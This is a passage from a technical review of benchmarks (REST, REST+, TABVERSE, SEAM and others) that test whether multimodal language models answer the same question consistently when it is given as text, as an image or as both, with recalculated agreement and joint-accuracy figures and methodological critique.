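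Later research also found little benefit from adding an image to text. In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models logic problems that depend on a single fact, such as "Erin is friendly". They presented the fact as a sentence, as synthetic speech or as a simple diagram, and always typed the rules and the question. When the models received the fact in all three forms at once, their average accuracy was 90.7%, which was 9.7 points higher than with the diagram alone and 10.9 higher than with speech alone, but 5.7 points lower than with the sentence alone. Baichuan-Omni and Phi-4 lost 11 to 13 points relative to the sentence alone, while the other two models changed by less than one point. Wang and colleagues also compared forms on IsoBench, where text plus image again gave little or no gain over text.

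*CrossMath* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) poses each mathematics problem as text only, as an image only, and as both together. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), a paper on whether visual training helps models with text-only tasks, the Qwen models that Xu and colleagues tested did best on the text-only versions. Since the combined versions also contain the text, the image seems to have distracted the models rather than helped them.

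Xu and colleagues also supply each picture in four styles: the original, one without a border, one with a beige background, and one with a different font and colours. A drop in accuracy between two styles can't be due to a change in the mathematics. Their example commands generate four answers per problem in whichever form the user selects. With four answers in every form, a researcher could calculate joint accuracy and check how often the model changes its answer when the form stays the same.

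IsoScratchPad was more useful for diagnosing errors on images than for correcting them. It beat answering directly from the image in all twelve combinations of model and task, by 0.8 to 18.7 points, but it beat the supplied text only once, for Gemini on physics. The comparison with supplied text indicates how much a model loses when it describes the image. On maximum flow, Claude 3 Opus scored 12.5% from the image, 22.7% from its own description and 73.4% from the supplied text. Since it could solve most of these problems from the supplied text, its own descriptions must often have been wrong or incomplete. In one physics question about magnets, Claude described the distance between them but omitted their sizes, which also affected the answer.

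GPT-4 Turbo lost much less accuracy when it worked from its own descriptions of the drawings. It scored 52.3% from those descriptions, close to its 56.3% from supplied text and well above its 36.7% from the drawings themselves. It had apparently read many drawings well enough but did worse when it had to read and calculate in a single step. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their four models, which recognised facts in every form and improved when prompted to recognise the facts before reasoning.

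### Equal accuracy in six forms

By 2026 the accuracy gap between text and images had almost closed for some models, at least on tables. *TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses 700 questions about 629 tables from five existing datasets. It writes each table in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown and renders each version as an image, so every question has six forms with the same cell contents. The models answered at temperature zero, which always picks the most probable next token, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly after light clean-up.

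| Model | HTML image | LaTeX image | Markdown image | HTML text | LaTeX text | Markdown text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 65.4% | 65.1% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.6% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46.1% | 45.3% | 45.4% | 53.4% | 51.3% | 53.1% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 44.4% | 39.1% | 42.7% | 40.0% | 35.4% | 36.6% |

Accuracy is no longer consistently higher on text. Of the thirteen vision-language models that Ahsan and colleagues tested, seven scored higher on HTML text than on the HTML image and six scored lower. Some of these differences may come from the wording of answers rather than their content. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, scored below the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B in every form, but recovered much of the difference under a looser scoring rule that accepts the right answer inside a longer reply.

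Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's six scores are almost identical, corresponding to between 455 and 460 correct answers out of 700. But by the bounds given earlier, they are consistent with a joint accuracy anywhere from 0% to 65%. The lower bound is zero because Gemini gave 1,455 wrong answers across the six forms, enough for it to have missed every question in at least one form. If errors were independent, joint accuracy would be about 8%. Even for the HTML text and its image alone, the possible range is 31% to 65%.

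The figure is very unlikely to be zero, since some questions are much easier than others, but it could be 60% or 40%, and the six accuracies aren't enough to determine which. That difference is large for a user who sends the same table as a web page one day and as a screenshot the next.

Ahsan and colleagues matched answers by question to label the questions by difficulty. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview answer each question from all three images, and labelled it "easy" if at least four of the six answers were right and "hard" otherwise. The same answers could also be used to calculate each model's joint accuracy over the three images. The labels alone are not enough, because a question is still "easy" if both models get it wrong from one image and right from the other two.

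This labelling also affects the scores. Half of the 700 questions are hard by design, with at most three of the six image answers right on each. If the two models repeat the answers they gave during labelling, their image accuracies can't average more than 75% on this set, however well they do on tables in general. The text scores have no such cap, so a small advantage for text in these two models could come from the selection of questions.

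Stable accuracy on one task also doesn't guarantee it on another. GPT-5.2 answered questions with similar accuracy on images of tables drawn from HTML, LaTeX and Markdown, scoring between 54.5% and 56.1%. But when Ahsan and colleagues asked for the number of rows and columns, it was right for 32.9% of the HTML images, 57.7% of the LaTeX images and 80.3% of the Markdown images. The cell contents were the same, so the difference must come from the layout or from how GPT-5.2 treats the header row in each layout.

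### The case for reporting each form separately

A separate accuracy for each form is easy to calculate and understand. Nobody has to match answers across forms, so one team can test a model on text and another can add the images later. Separate accuracies also show which form is weak, which joint accuracy can't do. On Fu and colleagues' breakpoint task, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved every problem when given the formula or the code, but only 1.2% when given the plot. Its joint accuracy is therefore also 1.2%. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that Gemini couldn't count breakpoints at all, when it failed only on the plots.

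The separate accuracies determine joint accuracy here only because two of the three are perfect. When a model has middling scores in many forms, as the newer Gemini does on tables, the separate scores barely constrain joint accuracy.

Accuracy in one form is the right number for someone who uses only that form. A company whose software always sends tables to GPT-5.2 as HTML text can plan around 57.4% accuracy, to the extent that its tables resemble the benchmark's, and doesn't need to know whether the model would solve the same items from a screenshot. But the company needs to be sure that the form never changes. In the Claude app, for example, it changes when a PDF runs past 100 pages.

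When a benchmark varies the form, joint accuracy is a useful addition to the separate scores, and it takes almost no extra work once every item has an answer in every form. For Gemini on the tables, it could be computed without new runs by counting the questions on which all six existing answers are right.

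## REST and REST+: one question as text, as a picture and as a mixture

Van Sprang and colleagues built REST, the Render-Equivalence Stress Test, to compare a model's answers to the same question presented as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. They released it in December 2025 and presented it in 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Readers can use their tables to calculate how often a model answers the same question correctly in all three forms.

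### Four sources, three forms and a reading test

The questions come from four sources. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, ARC has multiple-choice school science questions, and GSM-Symbolic has arithmetic word problems with numerical answers. The fourth source is the researchers' own set of 150 equation puzzles, the kind shown at the start. A program generated 50 puzzles with three letters, 50 with four and 50 with five, and checked that each has only one solution. Because the puzzles are new, no model can have been trained on them.

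Van Sprang and colleagues left out questions longer than 800 characters and questions with LaTeX code, which has no single correct transcription. They rendered the rest in black DejaVu Sans on white at 200 dots per inch. In the mixed form, a multiple-choice question appears as a picture with typed options, while a word problem or puzzle has its facts in the picture and its final question typed. The researchers also tested four models with the typed and pictured parts swapped. The three open models scored lower after the swap in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 5.7 points, but GPT-5-mini scored higher in all three of its comparisons.

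Each item takes four separate calls to the model, one to transcribe the picture and three to answer the question as text, as a picture and as a mixture. The temperature is zero where the model allows it, and a reply can have at most 1,024 tokens, or 2,048 for the puzzles. A reply without a readable final answer counts as wrong.

The main scores cover only items whose letters and digits the model transcribed perfectly. This check ignores operators, so a plus sign copied as a minus would pass, but van Sprang and colleagues report that also checking mathematical symbols left the consistency scores unchanged. A more serious weakness is that the model transcribes and solves in separate calls, so it can transcribe a picture perfectly and still misread it when solving.

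### Agreement from 6.6% to 90.7%

The table shows the agreement rate for eight of the fifteen models. The last column is the Cross-Modality Failure Rate, the share of the items a model solves in at least one form that it misses in another.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | Word problems | Equations | Average agreement | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 93.3% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 90.7% | 8.7% |
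| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 92.0% | 90.3% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3% | 92.9% | 93.4% | 69.1% | 84.7% | 13.6% |
| InternVL3-14B | 81.7% | 93.8% | 87.5% | 50.7% | 78.4% | 19.6% |
| Mistral-Small | 75.8% | 88.8% | 88.5% | 41.3% | 73.6% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 74.9% | 87.6% | 41.4% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 40.3% |
| Phi-4 | 8.8% | 12.1% | 37.5% | 1.3% | 14.9% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 2.3% | 4.0% | 20.3% | 0.0% | 6.6% | 98.0% |

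Even GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, fails in at least one form on 8.7% of the items it can solve. Misreading the picture explains little of the inconsistency. Including the items a model transcribed imperfectly lowers its average agreement by at most 1.6 points, largely because most models transcribed over 90% of the items perfectly.

The average gives each source the same weight, so 150 puzzles count as much as all the MMLU questions. Most of the spread among the leading models comes from those puzzles. Without them, the top four averages would lie between 87.7% and 90.3%. The order of the top two models isn't meaningful, since different results on three puzzles would be enough to reverse it.

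The lowest score, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's, also needs a correction. The model answered the transcription prompt for the puzzles by repeating the prompt's example, so it had no perfectly transcribed puzzles to score, and Van Sprang and colleagues gave it the worst possible result for that source. Its average over the other three sources is 8.9%, which is still very low.

Phi-4's result on MMLU is stranger because it is close to what independent errors across the three forms would produce. Its accuracies are 47.0% on text, 44.2% on the mixed form and 31.4% on pictures. If its errors were independent, it would solve 6.5% of the questions in all three forms and 79.7% in at least one. The actual figures are 8.2% and 80.1%. MMLU mixes easy and hard questions, which should make a model's successes overlap much more than this. This may be because Phi-4 often failed to give its answer in the required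 layout, on different questions in each form. The scores do not separate such replies from wrong answers.

### Three models, item by item

Joint accuracy is coverage × (1 − failure rate), so readers can calculate it from the published tables. The values below are for GPT-5-mini and the two cases with the most instructive gaps between accuracy and agreement.

| | Phi-4, word problems | Mistral-Small, equations | GPT-5-mini, equations |
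|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 76.5% | 60.7% | 98.7% |
| Mixed accuracy | 55.8% | 62.0% | 95.3% |
| Image accuracy | 54.5% | 62.0% | 97.3% |
| Right in at least one form | 85.9% | 82.0% | 100% |
| Right in all three forms | 36.7% | 39.3% | 91.9% |
| Right in all three if errors were independent | 23.3% | 23.3% | 91.5% |
| Same answer in all three forms | 37.5% | 41.3% | 91.9% |

Phi-4 solves 76.5% of the word problems as text, but fewer than half of those in both the image and mixed forms. Part of the loss comes from pictures being harder for it, with an image accuracy of 54.5%. Its joint accuracy, the share of problems it solves in all three forms, is 17.8 points below that, because it also misses problems in text or the mixed form that it solves from the picture.

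The accuracies imply that 27.5% of all problems were solved in exactly two forms and 21.7% in exactly one. The three accuracies add up to 186.8 points, and the 36.7% of problems solved in all three forms contribute 3 × 36.7 = 110.1 of them. The other 76.7 points come from the 49.2% of problems solved in only one or two forms.

Mistral-Small solves 91 of the 150 puzzles as text, 93 in the mixed form and 93 as pictures. Judged by those scores alone, it would seem almost perfectly stable, but it solves only 59 puzzles in all three forms. It solves 36 in exactly two, 28 in exactly one and 27 in none. Of the 91 puzzles it solves as text, it gets 32 wrong in at least one other form. The number solved in all three is still well above what independent errors would give, which is unsurprising given that some puzzles have three letters and others five.

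Mistral-Small gives the same answer in all three forms on 62 puzzles, an agreement rate of 41.3%. That answer is correct on 59 of the puzzles and wrong on the other three.

GPT-5-mini transcribed 149 puzzles perfectly. It missed 2 of them as text, 7 in the mixed form and 4 as pictures. These 13 errors fall on 12 different puzzles, so its joint accuracy is 137 out of 149, one puzzle above the minimum possible given its accuracy on each form. Independent errors would produce about the same result. GPT-5-mini missed no puzzle in all three forms. The errors look like occasional slips, and it might make as many if it answered the same form three times.

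DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny gives matching answers on 20.3% of the word problems but solves only 0.2% in all three forms. Such a weak model seems unlikely to reach the same wrong number three times on a fifth of the problems, so missing answers may have counted as matches. Stronger models do repeat wrong answers on MMLU. InternVL3-14B gives matching answers on 81.7% of the questions there and is correct in all three forms on about 74.0%, while the figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 are 84.5% and 79.7%. Claude's lead is 2.8 points in agreement but about 5.7 points in getting all three forms right.

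### Do models prefer text?

Across their results, van Sprang and colleagues find text easiest for models, followed by the mixed form and then pictures. They conclude that models inherently perform better with text. The older sources support this, with accuracy averaging 5 to 8 points higher on text than on pictures across the fifteen models.

On the new puzzles, though, text has little advantage on average. Mean accuracy is 51.3% from text and 50.3% from pictures, and six of the fifteen models do better from pictures. InternVL3-2B scores 33.3% from pictures and only 14.0% from text. Phi-4 scores 17.3% from pictures and 13.3% from text, although it does far better with text on every older source.

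One possible reason is that the older questions have circulated as text for years, so models may have met some of them in training. Van Sprang and colleagues reject this as the main cause of inconsistency because inconsistency remains on the new puzzles, and Mistral-Small's results show they are right. But familiarity could still account for much of the advantage of text. The puzzles' small set of symbols could also account for much of it, since it may make their pictures unusually easy to process. Testing models on newly written word problems would help decide between these explanations.

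### Transcribing the picture before solving it

In these experiments, asking models to write out a pictured problem before solving it had effects on accuracy ranging from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 19. This step ought to help if a model transcribes the picture perfectly and solves typed problems well.

| Model and questions | Directly from picture | Transcribing first | Typed text |
|---|---|---|---|
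| Phi-3.5, ARC | 37.9% | 57.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, word problems | 50.5% | 59.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, equations | 75.2% | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 77.0% | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small, ARC | 70.0% | 57.2% | 69.1% |
| InternVL3-2B, equations | 33.3% | 9.3% | 14.0% |

Transcription recovers most of the accuracy that Qwen2.5-VL-32B loses on the puzzles when they are shown as pictures. It recovers about half or less of the loss for Phi-3.5 and Gemini. InternVL3-2B does better from pictures than from text, and transcription lowers its score to about its text level. GPT-5-mini gains about one point on each source.

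Van Sprang and colleagues take the mixed results as further evidence that reading errors are not the main problem. That is plausible, but the transcript also uses up part of the limited reply, and a small model may handle two tasks in one prompt badly. Fu and colleagues' IsoScratchPad, which withholds the picture while the model solves the problem, caused no such losses, so the losses here may come from the way the prompt combines the tasks.

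### Ten pictures of the same question

REST+ tests whether the look of a picture affects a model's answers. Van Sprang and colleagues sampled a tenth of the MMLU questions in each subject, 1,085 in all, and presented each one as typed text and as ten pictures. Nine of the pictures combine three fonts with three resolutions (50, 100 and 200 DPI), and the tenth has coloured text. REST+ has no form that mixes text and picture. A model answers each question once from text and ten times from pictures, and also transcribes each picture, for a total of 22,785 calls.

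Agreement over the eleven forms ranges from 5.8% to 72.1%. InternVL3-14B has the highest agreement, ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures look much worse than REST's, but the two benchmarks use different questions and require different numbers of answers to match. The table separates these two differences.

| Model | REST, all four sources | REST, MMLU only | REST+, only 200 DPI | REST+, all eleven forms |
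|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 85.8% | 84.0% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 84.5% | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 83.3% | 79.8% | 69.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 74.9% | 71.7% | 63.8% |

Gemini's agreement is higher on REST+ than on REST, although REST+ requires more answers to match, because REST+ leaves out the word problems and puzzles, on which Gemini does badly. GPT-5-mini's agreement is about the same on REST's MMLU questions and on the 200 DPI renderings, but is 16 points lower across all eleven forms. So a fall from 90.7% to 67.6% does not mean that changing the font or colour is more disruptive than switching from text to a picture.

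Small pictures explain part of the change at the top of the ranking. GPT-5-mini has higher agreement than InternVL3-14B at 200 DPI but lower at 50 DPI, 75.1% against 78.4%. InternVL3 turns each picture into roughly 1,600 visual tokens at all three resolutions. Qwen2.5-VL-32B uses about 980 at 200 DPI and about 106 at 50 DPI, but its agreement drops by only two points.

The transcription filter also makes the ranking harder to interpret. Each model's text accuracy is the same in the filtered and unfiltered tables, so the filter seems to remove individual unreadable pictures and keep the question. If so, a model that misreads many pictures would have fewer answers per question that need to match, which would favour Claude Haiku 4.5. It transcribed only 57.4% of the 50 DPI pictures perfectly, and its agreement is 65.7% with the filter and 45.8% without it.

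### Resolution, colour and font

Without the filter, Claude's agreement rises from 53.6% at 50 DPI to 76.3% at 200 DPI. With the filter, it is 78.5% at 50 DPI and 76.8% at 200 DPI, so the apparent effect of resolution on Claude comes from failures to read the picture. Mistral-Small's agreement still rises after filtering, from 69.7% at 50 DPI to 79.0% at 200 DPI. That fits Shi's finding that a model can read small characters correctly and still answer less well when the text is small.

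Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models are generally more consistent at higher resolution, even when they can read the text. This holds for Mistral-Small and GPT-5-mini, but both Gemma models have lower filtered agreement at 200 DPI than at 50. Neither result isolates the effect of resolution, because the pictures a model can still read at 50 DPI may belong to easier questions.

Resolution also affects how many tokens a picture uses. Some developers hope to save tokens by giving models long texts as pictures, and DeepSeek-OCR reports 97% transcription accuracy with one visual token for every ten text tokens. In REST+, only Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered more accurately from pictures than from typed text while using fewer tokens. It scored 81.8% at 50 DPI, against 80.0% from text with about 142 tokens. Mistral-Small also used slightly fewer tokens at 50 DPI than for text, but it scored 78.3%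 instead of 81.9%.

The evidence that text colour affects accuracy is weak. Van Sprang and colleagues report that most models answer better from red or yellow text than from black, and that every model does better with at least one of the six colours. But each question appears in only one of the six colours, so each colour covers a different set of about 180 questions, while black covers all 1,085. If the questions printed in red happened to be easier, nearly every model would appear to benefit from red.

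The results look rather like that. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Qwen2.5-VL-32B all score higher on red and lower on blue than on black. With only 180 questions per colour, differences of a few points can also arise by chance, and the best of six colours will usually beat the overall average. A sound test would print the same questions in every colour.

Accuracy stayed within about two points across fonts for most models, but *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that text style significantly affects accuracy, especially for handwriting.

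### Photographs of chessboards

Tests with rendered text don't show whether the inconsistency extends to ordinary images, so Van Sprang and colleagues asked six models yes-or-no questions about chess positions, such as whether the white bishop can capture a black pawn in one move. They gave each position as a photograph, a computer-drawn diagram and a list of pieces. GPT-5-mini answered 61.5% of questions correctly from photographs, 94.0% from diagrams and 96.4% from text. "Image" here therefore covers two formats that differ greatly in difficulty.

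Agreement ranged from 58.5% to 77.5%, with GPT-5-mini highest. Its agreement score and accuracies cannot cover the same questions. With yes-or-no answers, the model can be right in all three forms on at most 61.5% of questions and wrong in all three on at most 3.6%, which would limit agreement to 65.1%. The researchers also tested whether the models had understood the board, and the agreement scores may include only positions that passed this test. If so, the scores show that models can still be inconsistent after recognising the pieces, but they are not directly comparable with the accuracies reported alongside them.

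### Small models and one answer per form

All fifteen models on the leaderboard are small or low-cost. Van Sprang and colleagues turned reasoning off for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and set it to minimal for GPT-5-mini. They later tried two larger open models. InternVL3-78B reached 80.8% agreement, compared with 78.4% for the 14B version, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 83.7%, slightly below the 32B version. Size alone therefore made little difference, but the published results include no models from after 2025 and none with full reasoning.

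Reasoning models appear to lose less accuracy when a question mixes text and pictures. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words in MMLU questions with pictures of the things they name, such as playing cards or a fuel tank, and tested 42 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others. The smallest fall was 4.2 points, for Gemini-3-Flash. Asking non-reasoning models to think step by step did not reliably narrow the gap, so the step-by-step prompts in REST are probably no substitute for a model trained to reason.

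The two experiments are not directly comparable. REST uses pictures of printed words, and Hua and colleagues found that accuracy fell much less with those than with pictures of the objects. They also compared accuracies rather than agreement. Still, their results and the small gaps Shi found for GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4 make it likely that recent reasoning models would do better on REST than most models on its leaderboard.

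Limits on reply length may add some inconsistency. Van Sprang and colleagues doubled the limit for the puzzles because 1,024 tokens were not always enough. If a model reasons longer about a picture than about the typed puzzle, it can run out of tokens only on the picture. The reply then counts as wrong, even if the model would have reached the right answer with more tokens. Raising the limit further, or counting unfinished replies in each form, would show how often this happens.

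Each model also answered each form only once, so the scores include an unknown amount of random variation between runs. This matters most for strong models, because the few items on which their answers differed between forms could all be due to that variation. The small number of puzzles also makes it less certain how a model would do on similar ones. The 95% interval for agreement on the puzzles runs from about 86% to 95% for GPT-5-mini and from about 34% to 49% for Mistral-Small. Mistral-Small's agreement is therefore clearly low for a single run, but the difference between GPT-5-mini's 91.9% and Claude's 92.0% is too small to show which model is more consistent.

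### Similar representations and consistent answers

Van Sprang and colleagues also examined the internal vectors of the open models, suspecting that a model answers more consistently when its vectors for a picture and for the matching text are more alike. To measure this similarity separately from REST, they used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and paired each with its label, such as "dog", both as typed text and as an image of the written word.

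For each version, they averaged the vectors of its tokens at a given layer. They then compared the average image vector **i** with the average text vector **t** by cosine similarity:

> sim(**i**, **t**) = (**i** · **t**) ÷ (‖**i**‖ × ‖**t**‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For each image, the researchers looked for the most similar of the 1,000 texts. The model's similarity score is the share of images matched to the right text, at the layer where that share was highest. The researchers repeated the search from text to image and did the same with the written words.

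Models with higher similarity scores had higher agreement on REST. In their abstract, van Sprang and colleagues suggest that inconsistent reasoning arises when text and image vectors occupy distinct regions. The correlation can't establish that this separation causes the inconsistency. It covers at most eleven open models, ten of which form five same-family pairs. More capable models may also have both better-matched vectors and more consistent answers. Agreement on REST also rises with scores on MMMU, a general test of questions about images, which fits this simpler explanation.

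The comparison is also between models, so it doesn't show that a model changes its answer on the questions where its text and image vectors differ most. Van Sprang and colleagues acknowledge that the causal question is open. They propose training a model to make the vectors more alike and checking whether agreement rises.

### Predicting disagreement and causing it

In a November 2026 study, Cho and Park examined individual items and changed models' internal vectors directly, though they compared audio with images and included no typed version of the evidence. Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5 answered multiple-choice questions from two groups of tasks, one with 1,350 items and one with 465. Depending on the model and task, the audio and image answers differed on 23% to 70% of items.

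Cho and Park took the vector at the point where the model is about to output its answer letter. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that weights and adds the vector's components, to predict which of the four letters the model would choose. The probe's weights define three directions, which they call the answer subspace. By the final layer, a vector's position along these directions identified the model's letter 94% to nearly 100% of the time, whether the letter was right or wrong.

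Cho and Park then removed the answer subspace from the audio and image vectors and trained a second probe to predict, from what remained, whether the two answers would differ. It was right 66% to 73% of the time, where chance is 50%, and two directions held nearly all of the signal. A probe limited to the answer subspace was right only 50% to 65% of the time. They conclude that the information predicting disagreement lies mainly outside the answer subspace.

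That conclusion depends on the kind of probe. The two answers determine whether they differ, so the answer subspace does contain this information, but a linear probe can't extract it properly. A linear probe adds a score for the audio answer to a score for the image answer and predicts agreement if the total is high enough. Together, the matching pairs A–A and B–B contain the same answers as the mismatched pairs A–B and B–A, so their combined totals are equal. No set of scores can therefore put both matching pairs above the threshold and both mismatched pairs below it. The signal outside the answer subspace is therefore extra information, perhaps about how hard or ambiguous an item is, a possibility Cho and Park raise.

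To find out which directions affect behaviour, they added a push along chosen directions about three-quarters of the way through each model:

> new vector = old vector + α × (a step in the chosen subspace)

α is the size of the push, in standard deviations of the subspace's values. At α = 40, a push in the answer subspace changed 83% to 100% of the answers. A push along the disagreement directions changed at most 5%, generally no more than pushes along random directions did. The same push in the answer subspace changed at most 3% when applied at an earlier layer, where a probe could not yet read the answer reliably.

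The contrast is partly due to the unit of α. In Qwen2.5-Omni on the larger task group, values vary about nine times as much in the answer subspace as along the disagreement directions, so the same α gives a push about nine times as long there. When the pushes were of similar length, 9% of answers changed in the answer subspace (α = 5) and 1.5% along the disagreement directions (α = 40). The answer subspace still has more effect, but the difference is much smaller than 98% against 1.5%.

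The experiment closest to cross-modal inconsistency used items on which the audio and image answers agreed. Pushing the answer subspace for only one input made the answers differ on 77% to 100% of these items. Applying the same push to both inputs made them differ on only 5% to 25%, because the two answers usually changed together. This pattern required very large pushes. At α = 5 or less, pushing both inputs caused more disagreement than pushing one.

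So Cho and Park can cause disagreement by shifting one answer but not the other. This intervention comes close to changing the answer directly. It does not explain why an ordinary audio clip and an ordinary picture lead the model to different answers. That difference must depend on something earlier in the processing.

The study's more useful result for REST is that a signal can predict disagreement without being an effective way to change the answer. Van Sprang and colleagues' similarity scores could be such a signal. The study also weakens the idea that separate regions are enough to cause inconsistency. In all six combinations of model and task, a probe perfectly distinguished audio vectors from image vectors, yet the models gave matching answers on many items. A separation present on every item can't by itself explain why answers match on some items and not others.

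## SEAM: chess, chemistry, music and graphs in two notations

Good results on REST's pictures of printed text are weak evidence of how well a model handles diagrams. Tang and colleagues released SEAM (Semantically Equivalent Across Modalities) in August 2025 to test models on diagrams, using the paired notations described at the start.

### Sixteen tasks in four subjects

| Subject | Text | Image | Tasks |
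|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | FEN string | Board | Find a piece that attacks two or more enemy pieces; pick the legal move; solve a puzzle; evaluate the position |
| Chemistry | SMILES string | Structure diagram | Count carbon atoms; count hydrogen atoms; work out molecular weight; match a description |
| Music | ABC notation | Sheet music | Count a given note; count the bars; name the form; find a dotted rhythm |
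| Graphs | Adjacency matrix | Points joined by lines | Find a cycle; count the paths between two points; pick a valid path; list the points in order of distance |

SMILES and ABC are the text notations for molecules and tunes, and an adjacency matrix marks each connection between two points with a 1. Each of the 16 tasks has 200 questions with four options, 3,200 questions in all. Tang and colleagues put every question to 21 models in three conditions: text only, image only, and both, with the same instructions and options each time.

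The wrong options are meant to be tempting. Wrong carbon counts differ from the right one by multiples of three, and wrong chess evaluations differ by multiples of about three pawns. One graph task offers as an option a cycle that exists only if the solver ignores the direction of the arrows. Tang and colleagues argue that if the questions were too easy or too hard, a model would score about the same in both notations.

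Badly formatted replies may have lowered some models' scores on REST, but they should have little effect on SEAM's results. When simple rules fail to extract the chosen letter, SEAM uses a second language model to do it. On GPT-4o's replies, a much larger extraction model picked the same letter as this one at least 99.7% of the time.

### Agreement compared with chance

The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the two accuracies using the chance-agreement formula given earlier, and SEAM does not report them.

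| Model | Text | Image | Both | Text–image agreement | Expected if independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 63.2% | 85.7% | 62.7% | 53.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7% | 65.3% | 83.0% | 63.0% | 53.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 82.7% | 57.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 50.2% | 75.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3% | 59.1% | 67.9% | 59.4% | 47.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7% | 47.5% | 51.9% | 44.7% | 33.9% | 92.8% |

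If GPT-5's text and image answers were independent, both would be right on 0.804 × 0.632 = 50.8% of items. Both would be wrong on 0.196 × 0.368 = 7.2%, and a third of those, 2.4%, would be the same wrong option, for a total agreement of 53.2%. GPT-5's accuracy is 17.2 points higher in text than in images, so its answers must differ on at least 17.2% of items and can agree on at most 82.8%.

The observed 62.7% is about a third of the way from chance to the ceiling. The other models in the table are also closer to chance than to their ceilings.

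The same figures imply that GPT-5's joint accuracy, the share of items it solves in both notations, must be between 53.2% and 62.7%. It can't exceed the agreement rate, which is 62.7%, and if it were below 53.2%, there would be too few shared failures to make up the rest of the agreement. (The chance figure is also 53.2%, by coincidence.) So when the items GPT-5 solves in text are shown as images, it solves between 66% and 78% of them.

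Of the two Claude models, the one with higher text accuracy answers less consistently across text and image versions of a problem. Claude 4.1 Opus scores 8.4 points higher in text than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its image accuracy is slightly lower and its agreement across versions is 57.5%, compared with 59.4% for Sonnet.

Tang and colleagues also compare agreement with chance, but their chance curve assumes that a model is equally accurate in both notations, and they place each model on the curve by its average accuracy. If that is the average on their leaderboard, it includes the condition with both inputs. The agreement expected by chance is then 57.0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, almost exactly what it achieved, and 60.4% for GPT-5. Using the separate text and image accuracies puts both models further above chance. Even with this correction, most models are much nearer to chance than to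 perfect agreement, as Tang and colleagues conclude.

Pooling the tasks distorts the comparison too, because it ignores large differences in difficulty between questions. Calculating chance agreement for each subject and then averaging raises it from 50.2% to 52.2% for Claude 4.1 Opus, which shrinks the margin above chance from 7.3 to 5.3 points. GPT-5's chance agreement hardly changes, because music is one of its better subjects in text and by far its worst in images. Difficulty also varies between tasks and items within a subject, so part of the remaining margin may only reflect questions that are easy in both notations. Tempting wrong options can also raise chance agreement, which would be 58.0% for GPT-5 if all its wrong answers to each question went to the same option.

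Some of the disagreement is probably random. Tang and colleagues used each model's default sampling settings, and their script for OpenAI models has a default temperature of 0.7, at which a model can give different answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 changed its answer on 12.4% of items when the image was added to the text, so random variation in its text answers is unlikely to explain most of the 37.3% of items on which its text and image answers differ. Its image answers could vary more, especially on items where it is close to guessing.

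### Four subjects, four different gaps

| | GPT-5: text | Image | Both | Claude 4.1 Opus: text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% | 74.6% | 73.4% | 80.6% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Chemistry | 91.0% | 75.8% | 93.3% | 94.5% | 85.1% | 94.6% |
| Music | 80.6% | 34.3% | 76.4% | 58.1% | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| Graphs | 79.1% | 68.4% | 99.9% | 97.4% | 39.4% | 93.6% |

GPT-5's two chess accuracies are close, but they are consistent with agreement anywhere from 46% to 96%. Tang and colleagues report agreement only for all subjects combined, so the actual figure for chess is unknown.

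SEAM reports that in chess and chemistry, models often do as well from images as from text, or slightly better. Its figures support this for chess, where 13 of the 21 models score higher from the board image than from text. In chemistry, only two models score higher from images, and both are small models that score below 30% from text.

On sheet music, no model gets more than 41% right, and guessing would give 25%. The images may be too small. Each is 600 × 600 pixels and holds 24 to 48 bars. At four bars to a line, 48 bars take up twelve lines, which leaves at most 50 pixels of height per line for the five staff lines, the notes and the space between staves. If a model can't make out the notes, the image version doesn't pose the same problem as the text version.

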